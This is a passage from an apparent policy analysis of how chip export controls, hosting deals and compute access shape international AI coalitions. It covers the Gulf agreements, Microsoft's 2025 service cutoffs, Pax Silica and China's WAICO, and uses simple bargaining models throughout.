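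This helps with a weakness in customer screening. A cloud provider earns money from every customer it accepts, but a bank can lose its whole loan if serving the customer turns out to be illegal, and the bank asks its questions before the chips are installed. Banks haven't always asked. The Information's *How JPMorgan, Citi Missed Megaspeed Risks* reports that JPMorgan and Citigroup lent money in 2025 to an operator that did business with Megaspeed. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) reports that both banks have now added export-control terms to the loan for Bridge, a former Megaspeed supplier. They seem to have done so because of the threat of a rule rather than out of ordinary caution. But banks screen customers to make sure they are repaid, so they will still readily finance a Chinese tenant that has a license.

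The rule caused only some of the delays. Zankore's loan had missed its end-of-October target before BIS published the rule, and Nvidia's terms for buying the start-up's unsold capacity were unfinished. The delays may also be temporary. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of four affected loans worth $7.8 billion, about 16% of the region's lending since 2023, none of which had been canceled.

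The five host countries acquired data centers through private deals, with no agreement between governments about who could use them. The United States imposed conditions only afterward, when the industry in these countries already depended on Chinese tenants. It has plenty of leverage over the hosts, but it has given them little reason to see themselves as members of a coalition.

### The Gulf: terms before chips

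The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are not on the list of five, though both have needed licenses for advanced American AI chips since 2023. The governments negotiated first in those two cases.

In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would use most of it. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with about a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centers in the country. The UAE promised to keep the chips from being diverted, and to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large as its own. The first big project on the campus, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI and its partners, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026.

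Saudi Arabia is pursuing data centers through Humain, a company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. In May 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply Humain with several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. In November 2025 Humain and Elon Musk's company xAI announced plans for a 500-megawatt data center in the kingdom.

The first approved exports were well below the headline numbers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized exports equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain, provided they met security and reporting requirements. For G42, that is about a third of the 100,000 or so chips it would get in one year under the reported agreement. Sending chips in batches makes sense given the hold-up example, because a host that seized the first 35,000 would forfeit a much larger number still to come.

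G42's fifth of the chips also happens to be just under the 22% needed in the example to keep the host from breaking the agreement. The UAE earns rent and sells power as well. Its investments in American data centers act as a deposit, since the US government could freeze them if the UAE broke the agreement. Saudi Arabia and the UAE would probably still object to limits set by others. Belfield names both as importers that could "chafe" under an agreement that made chips conditional on AI regulation.

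In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had directly struck two of its data centers in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and water from firefighting caused further damage. Customers lost services and had to move work to other regions. These were ordinary cloud data centers, not the new AI campus, but a campus of several gigawatts is much larger and at least as hard to hide.

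The strikes are a stronger argument against the size of the Gulf projects than against hosting any data centers there. Amazon's customers could move their work because Amazon has data centers on several continents. A coalition with most of its best chips in Abu Dhabi would have nowhere to move a large training run. It would also have to agree in advance on who defends the site and who pays for any lost chips, since members that had never promised to defend the Emirates might find that their compute depended on defending the country.

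### Who gains leverage

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain how a state can turn an economic network into a means of coercion. Networks tend to grow around a few hubs that nearly everyone has to use. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect). To do either, the state also needs domestic institutions that let it give the order.

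Their two cases turned out differently for this reason. In SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, the United States and its allies could both monitor payments and cut off users, as long as they agreed. On the internet, Washington could make American companies hand over information but had no institutions for requiring them to shut other states out. Rented compute used to resemble the internet case, because American companies dominated chips and cloud services but BIS had said in 2009 that it did not regulate the renting out of computing capacity. The November 2026 rule gave Washington a way to order companies to cut off access.

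Whether a host gains similar power depends on what is scarce. Lehdonvirta and colleagues draw on research on undersea cables to distinguish between power from territory and power from ownership. The early fiber-optic cables across the Atlantic had many owners but came ashore at a few places in Britain and the United States, so those two states gained power from territory. Newer cables come ashore in many places but belong to a few large cloud companies, so power has shifted to the companies' home states. AI chips are more like the newer cables, because dozens of countries have suitable sites for data centers while one company supplies most of the chips.

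Hosts have some bargaining power because they can choose between American and Chinese providers. In the same October 2023 survey, Lehdonvirta and colleagues found 316 cloud sites in 37 countries and territories outside the United States and mainland China, 219 belonging to American providers and 97 to Chinese ones. Countries that imported relatively more from the United States tended to have more American sites, and countries with a history of military disputes with either power tended to avoid that power's companies. Taiwan imports far more from China than from the United States, yet hosted only American sites. Lehdonvirta and colleagues conclude that host governments have more say in these choices than the great powers do. The evidence is only suggestive, because the sample is small and the links lose statistical significance in a model that also accounts for country-specific differences.

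Every host is harder to hold to its commitments if China offers an alternative. In the hold-up example, a host that expects equally good chips from elsewhere in three years needs nearly four times the yearly benefit it would otherwise need to keep its word. For now, Chinese chips are slower than American ones and in short supply, which favors the American side.

Some hosts will also try to reduce the supplier's power over them. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of sovereignty with different requirements for European ownership and location, and would effectively keep foreign providers out of sensitive work. A European member might therefore reject the American ownership that makes a US-led coalition's exclusion rules easiest to enforce.

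A host with cheap energy can threaten to cut it off, but Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that such a threat may work only once, since providers will then move elsewhere. A small host's threat may not work even once. In the earlier pool of 10,000 chips, six members used 9,000 at the busiest time. A host with 1,000 of those chips could switch them all off without making anyone wait, while a host with 4,000 could stop a third of the members' work at that time. The AI Diffusion Rule's location limits would have reduced the leverage of any one second-tier country by keeping it to a small share of a provider's chips.

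### Choosing the hosts

A coalition gains from hosting when the new site brings power the coalition needs, and when the coalition could lose the site without losing essential work. The host should earn most of its income from members or depend on them for new chips, and it should expect the supply of chips to continue. Someone must also enforce the customer rules at the site. This could be a capable and willing host, or a foreign operator whose home state will punish it for failing.

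Hosting weakens a coalition when non-members pay most of the rent for the compute, because the host then loses money whenever it enforces the rules. It also weakens the coalition when one host has so large a share of the compute that other members can't risk a dispute with it. Delivering all the chips at once is harmful too, because the host then has little more to gain by cooperating. A supplier state that is likely to change its policy should expect problems even with hosts that intended to follow the rules.

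Members can also hold each other's chips as security. Suppose A hosts C's ten units while C hosts ten of A's. If C seizes A's chips, A keeps C's, so neither gains by cheating, and C no longer has to rely only on a larger neighbor's word. C's debt of 30 unit-months upsets this balance slightly. If the chips have three useful years left and hold their value, ten units provide 360 unit-months of work. C would gain 390 unit-months by keeping A's chips and never repaying the loan, and would lose 360. If C hosted only nine of A's units, it would gain 354 (324 from the chips and 30 from the unpaid debt) and still lose 360. A should therefore keep its tenth unit at home until C has repaid.

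## Membership: whether access to compute makes states join and stay

Members that hold each other's chips have a reason to keep their promises, but a state needs a different reason to join. Its government will weigh the coalition's offer, and the burden of the coalition's rules, against what it could get outside.

Let m be the yearly value to a state of the coalition's compute, after paying any charges. Let k be the yearly cost of the obligations it accepts, and r the yearly value of its best alternative. The state gains by joining if

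m − k > r

This is the same as k < m − r, so the coalition can ask for obligations whose burden on a state is less than the difference in value between its offer and the state's best alternative. It can widen that difference by offering more or by making the alternatives worse.

### How much a coalition can ask for

Suppose a state could use 2,000 B200s for work worth $300 million a year to it. The coalition charges members $40 million a year for that many chips, roughly what they cost to own and run, so m is $260 million. The table shows amounts in millions of dollars a year.

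| The state's best alternative | Value of the alternative (r) | Most costly obligations it would accept (m − r) |
|---|---|---|
| No comparable compute | 0 | 260 |
| Renting at the November 2026 price of $9.52 an hour | 133 | 127 |
| Free use of a rival bloc's slower chips, which do half the work | 150 | 110 |
| Buying chips and running them itself for $60 million a year | 240 | 20 |
| Renting at the March 2026 price of $2.31 an hour | 260 | 0 |

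The coalition offers the same chips in every row, but the obligations it can ask for in return range in cost from $260 million to nothing. At the March price, the state could rent the chips on the market without accepting any rules. A coalition that relies on cheap compute to attract members should therefore worry about falling prices, which buyers and sellers seem to expect, judging by the long-term contracts of late 2026.

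Hardly any state that a coalition would invite fits the first row. Even Chinese companies have substitutes for rented compute, and most other states can rent it on the market whether or not they join.

Obligations also burden some states much more than others. A state with no AI developers gives up almost nothing by promising to regulate them strictly, so a little compute may persuade it to sign. States with large developers give up more and are also more likely to be able to buy their own chips, so the states whose promises matter most are the hardest to attract with compute.

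### Renting and owning as a repeated game

Every year after a state joins, it decides whether to keep following the rules, and the supplier decides whether to keep providing access. How much each can hurt the other depends on whether the member rents its chips or owns them.

A member that stops following the rules saves k every year. It loses the advantage of membership, but only once the coalition's chips stop working for it, L years later. The member also has to consider that the supplier might cut it off unfairly, for instance during a trade dispute. Let q be the yearly chance of this and T the cost of the disruption until access returns. If the member values next year's income at a fraction β of this year's, it keeps following the rules as long as

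k < β^L × (m − r − qT)

For rented chips, L is close to zero because the provider can end access the same day, but T can be large. For owned chips T is close to zero because installed chips keep running, but L may be several years. (A state that plans to break the rules can arrange its alternative beforehand, so only an unexpected cutoff costs T.)

This example uses the second row of the table, where m − r is $127 million, and sets β at 0.9. If an unfair cutoff loses a renter half a year's work, T is $150 million. When the yearly chance of such a cutoff is 10%, a renter would accept obligations of up to $112 million. An owner whose chips last three more years would accept up to $93 million, so renting supports stricter rules. When the chance is 30%, the renter's limit falls to $82 million and owning supports stricter rules. The two limits are equal when the chance is about 23%.

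If hospitals and payment systems run on the chips, T might be $600 million, and then renting is worse once the chance of an unfair cutoff exceeds 6%. A government may well think the chance is higher, given how often US export rules have changed since 2022. Rentals are easy to end, which helps the coalition punish cheating but also gives a prudent state reason not to depend on them.

The supplier has some reason not to cut a member off unfairly, because the other members will notice. If ten members raise their estimate of q from 10% to 30% after an unfair cutoff, each will accept $30 million a year less in obligations, for a total of $300 million a year. So a supplier with many members has more to lose from a cutoff that looks arbitrary. This protects members only if the supplier looks beyond the current dispute.

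### Three cutoffs in 2025

In 2025 Microsoft cut off three foreign users in cases that became public, each for a different reason.

The first was Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whom President Trump had sanctioned in February. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft acknowledged the disconnection but said it had never stopped serving the court itself.

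In July the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian company Rosneft owns about 49%. Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services within days. Nayara sued in Delhi and turned to an Indian email provider, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later. An Indian customer lost an American service because of sanctions that neither country had imposed.

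Microsoft made the third cutoff without a government order. In September it disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry, after the Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said this use broke its terms of service. According to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the data and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

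These cases are better evidence about q than about T. The supplier state, a third government or the company itself can start a cutoff, and a treaty with Washington would directly restrain only the supplier state. Email and stored recordings are fairly easy to move, but a large training run would be much harder to move in a year when few AI chips are available to rent. None of the three customers was renting chips on that scale.

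### How Europe responded

Microsoft had tried to reassure European governments even before the report about Khan. In April 2025 it promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and to write this promise into its contracts with governments. It also said it would arrange for European partners to keep services running if it lost. These promises lower both q and T somewhat, but Microsoft promised to sue rather than to disobey, and an American court would make the final decision.

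The International Criminal Court decided later that year to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. The EU's gigafactories and its planned sovereignty rules go further. Some of this would have happened anyway, since Europe also wants an AI industry for economic reasons.

Europe still cooperates with the United States, however. On 25 June 2026 the Commission signed the declaration of Pax Silica, a US-led group, on the EU's behalf (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The algebra suggests why a state might build backup capacity and also join a coalition. Backup capacity reduces the damage from a cutoff, which makes joining less dangerous. But a backup large enough to replace the coalition's compute also raises r and makes the state less willing to accept rules.

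Because of this distinction, a coalition may get stricter rules by helping members own a small reserve of chips than by insisting that they rent everything. Suppose the state in the example reduces T from $600 million to $150 million by owning 200 chips for its hospitals and payment systems and renting the rest. With a 10% chance of an unfair cutoff, the obligations it would accept rise from $67 million to $112 million, minus a small amount because r is higher.

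### Proposals that use access as an inducement

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies but open to most states that accept its terms. Members would regulate frontier AI to common standards and stop non-members from acquiring high-risk systems. The members that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. A central organization could send inspectors to enforce the standards, and members could assess each other. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier hardware and software.

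The poorer members could choose among several benefits, including subsidized use of finished models, cash, help with adapting models to local needs, and "dedicated inference capacity", which is a form of remote compute. Inference capacity probably suits most states better than chips for frontier training, because few of them could afford such training. O'Keefe warns that a state might defect and "still walk away with shared assets", such as compute or model weights. In the terms used above, such assets have a large L. Inference capacity in another member's data center avoids this problem because the state has nothing to take away. O'Keefe also expects China to offer technological aid with fewer conditions, which would raise r.

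Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty for nuclear weapons. A state could import advanced chips only if an International AI Agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Members would get permission to buy chips but would still have to pay for them. Belfield thinks it would be easier to keep non-members from getting chips than nuclear technology, because many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59.

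The agreement does not offer rented compute, but Belfield separately proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a joint project. Participants would share a very large cluster without each having to own one. Belfield acknowledges that the case for both the agreement and the joint project would weaken if developers needed much less compute or could spread training across distant sites, because states would then have better alternatives.

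Other proposals differ mainly in how much they require. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several and recommends a treaty of its own. Under this treaty, a developer that wanted to train a model above a compute threshold would have to submit to audits of the model, its security and its management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause the work if the risks were unacceptable.

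How much a state gives up by joining such a treaty depends heavily on the threshold. The thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. A single H100 running at 40% of its top speed reaches the lowest in about a month, at a rental cost of around $1,900, so that threshold would affect university laboratories. The highest costs about $19 million to reach and would affect far fewer developers. Most of the proposals would also revise the threshold as training becomes more efficient, so a state that joins can't know what k will be in five years.

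A 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and others includes a clear inducement. An international body would certify each jurisdiction's regulation of civilian AI, and states could then refuse to sell AI chips to jurisdictions without a certificate or to buy goods those jurisdictions made with AI. Several other proposals would reserve the largest training runs for a joint international laboratory.

| Proposal | What members must do | Chips or rented compute? |
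|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Regulate frontier AI, share its benefits, keep high-risk systems from outsiders | Both, with inference capacity as one option |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Obtain certification of their frontier AI rules | Chips, at the buyer's expense |
| Trager and others' certification | Meet international standards for civilian AI | Chips, at the buyer's expense |
| Joint international laboratory | Leave the largest training runs to the laboratory | Neither directly; a share in what it develops |

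Permission to buy chips is the cheapest benefit for a coalition to provide, but it attracts only states that can afford the chips. The chips also keep working after a state leaves the coalition.

### What Pax Silica promises

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven original signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the number had grown to 25.

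The founding declaration, reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, lists "compute and semiconductors" among areas for partnership and says that signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. It does not promise any amount of compute, or say who will provide it and at what price. The obligations are equally loose. Signatories intend to coordinate the enforcement of their own policies and to keep "countries or entities of concern" from controlling their data centers.

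A second declaration followed on 15 November 2026, when ten governments agreed to set up five working groups, including one on technology security. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the declaration left funding and implementation open. The State Department had announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this Congress had approved. The fund is meant for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Even if all of it were spent on compute, it would rent about 3,000 B200s for a year at the November price, shared among 25 signatories.

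Membership also does not decide who gets American chips. Singapore helped found Pax Silica and signed the November declaration, but four days later the new BIS rule put it on the list of five countries that need licenses for advanced AI chips. Canada is not on that list, though Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* names it among the important countries that the group leaves out. The United Arab Emirates, which also signed the declaration, negotiated its chip imports directly with Washington before Pax Silica existed.

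The State Department says that Pax Silica is "not about isolating others", according to Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies*. Real Instituto Elcano's *Pax Silica* describes the aim as a "political and material perimeter". For compute, that perimeter excludes China and a few other countries rather than all non-members. A state outside Pax Silica can therefore have better access than a member, so compute gives states almost no reason to join.

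Related commitments may work against a coalition for AI safety. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that it commits them to "pro-growth policies over strict regulations". A signatory that wanted to regulate frontier AI strictly would have to explain how this fit with the statement.

Members can also face opposition at home. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports mass demonstrations in the Philippines against a planned Pax Silica technology hub the size of about 3,000 football fields. Bean defends Pax Silica as the best available means of advancing American technology policy, but sees few tangible results so far and warns that partners need clear benefits. Guaranteed compute for signatories would be one such benefit, and the United States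 has the chips to provide it.

### What the World AI Cooperation Organization promises

China's alternative starts from wide access. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). By mid-August, WAICO had 38 members. Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that China ratified the agreement in November.

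*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares the plans for WAICO with 14 other international AI bodies and agreements. It scores each on how broadly it admits members and on whether it emphasizes rights and safety or sovereignty and development. Only WAICO and an earlier Chinese initiative combine membership open to any sovereign state with a focus on sovereignty and development. Western-led groups such as the Global Partnership on AI usually expect members to share democratic values. WAICO does not, so k is low for a government that would not meet that expectation or would resent being judged on it.

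The benefits are also modest. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technologies and services among WAICO's aims. WAICO's main functions are harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software, and they include no pledge of compute. China has separately promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses over five years. If it reserved all of them for WAICO's other 37 members, each would get about 27 a year.

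China would find it hard to offer much compute, because its own developers are short of it. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links up to 8,192 of the company's chips. If each chip is 55% to 75% slower than an H100, the cluster matches about 2,000 to 3,700 H100s. If China shared it equally among the other 37 members, each would get the equivalent of 55 to 100 H100s, worth at most $2.4 million a year at October 2026 prices.

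Open models are more valuable, but they give states no reason to join WAICO, because a state can download one without being a member. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) describes the goal as making AI "an international public good", which open models nearly are in the economic sense. Some observers expect the high cost of training to make Chinese companies stop releasing their best models, speculation that Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China discusses in DigiChina's *Forum*. If that happens, WAICO could give states a reason to join by offering members access to models that outsiders can't get.

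States don't yet have to choose between WAICO and Pax Silica. Kazakhstan signed WAICO's founding agreement, and *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) lists it as a member of Pax Silica. As long as a state can belong to both groups, it keeps what one offers when it joins the other, so the second offer is not an alternative in the sense of r. Washington may make states choose. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that Washington was drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they couldn't belong to both camps. States that stayed with the United States would then have to give up everything WAICO offers. They would lose little for now, but the United States would be demanding this without promising them any compute in return.

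### A club with an owner

In both groups one state matters far more than the rest. Each WAICO member has one vote in its council, which seeks consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority, according to Sytnik (2026) in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. But these votes give members no control over China's chips. In the American case, BIS writes the rules alone and can exempt American companies, as it did with the license for Singapore and the other four countries. Economists could reasonably disagree about whether such an arrangement is a club.

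One view is that a compute pool run by the United States can still be a club, because whether a good is excludable and shareable doesn't depend on who makes the rules. The owner of a commercial gym sets the fees and opening hours, may use the equipment for free, and doesn't let customers vote, but people still join if membership is worth more to them than the alternatives. On this view, a state that joins an American-run pool is in the same position, and we need to know only whether membership is worth more to it than its alternatives.

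The other answer is that the members of Buchanan's clubs share the cost of a facility and choose the club's size for their own benefit, whereas an owner chooses it for profit. Take the earlier swimming pool, which costs 100 a year and causes each of n members a crowding cost of n, and suppose that using it is otherwise worth 30 to each member. A club run by its members admits ten and leaves each of them 10 better off. An owner can charge each member up to 30 − n, and earns the most by admitting 15 members at 15 each. The owner makes a profit of 125, while the members are more crowded and no better off than if they had not joined.

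A supplier state can do the same with obligations by raising k until members are barely willing to stay. They will then leave as soon as rents fall or a rival makes a slightly better offer.

The gym comparison works fairly well for compute alone. It fails for a coalition whose purpose is AI safety, because a gym owner doesn't endanger the customers by ignoring the gym's rules. The United States has many of the leading AI developers. If it exempted them from the safety rules, other members would follow the rules without getting much of the safety they joined for. They might still buy American compute, but they would have little reason to see the rules as their own.

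O'Keefe suggests procedures to "check the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". One such procedure would require the members to vote before the supplier could cut anyone off. Suppose the vote takes three months, during which a member that breaks the rules keeps its access, but lowers the yearly chance of an unfair cutoff from 20% to 5%. With T at $150 million, the renter in the example would then accept obligations of $116 million a year instead of $97 million. The supplier would give up the power to act alone and could ask for stricter rules in return.
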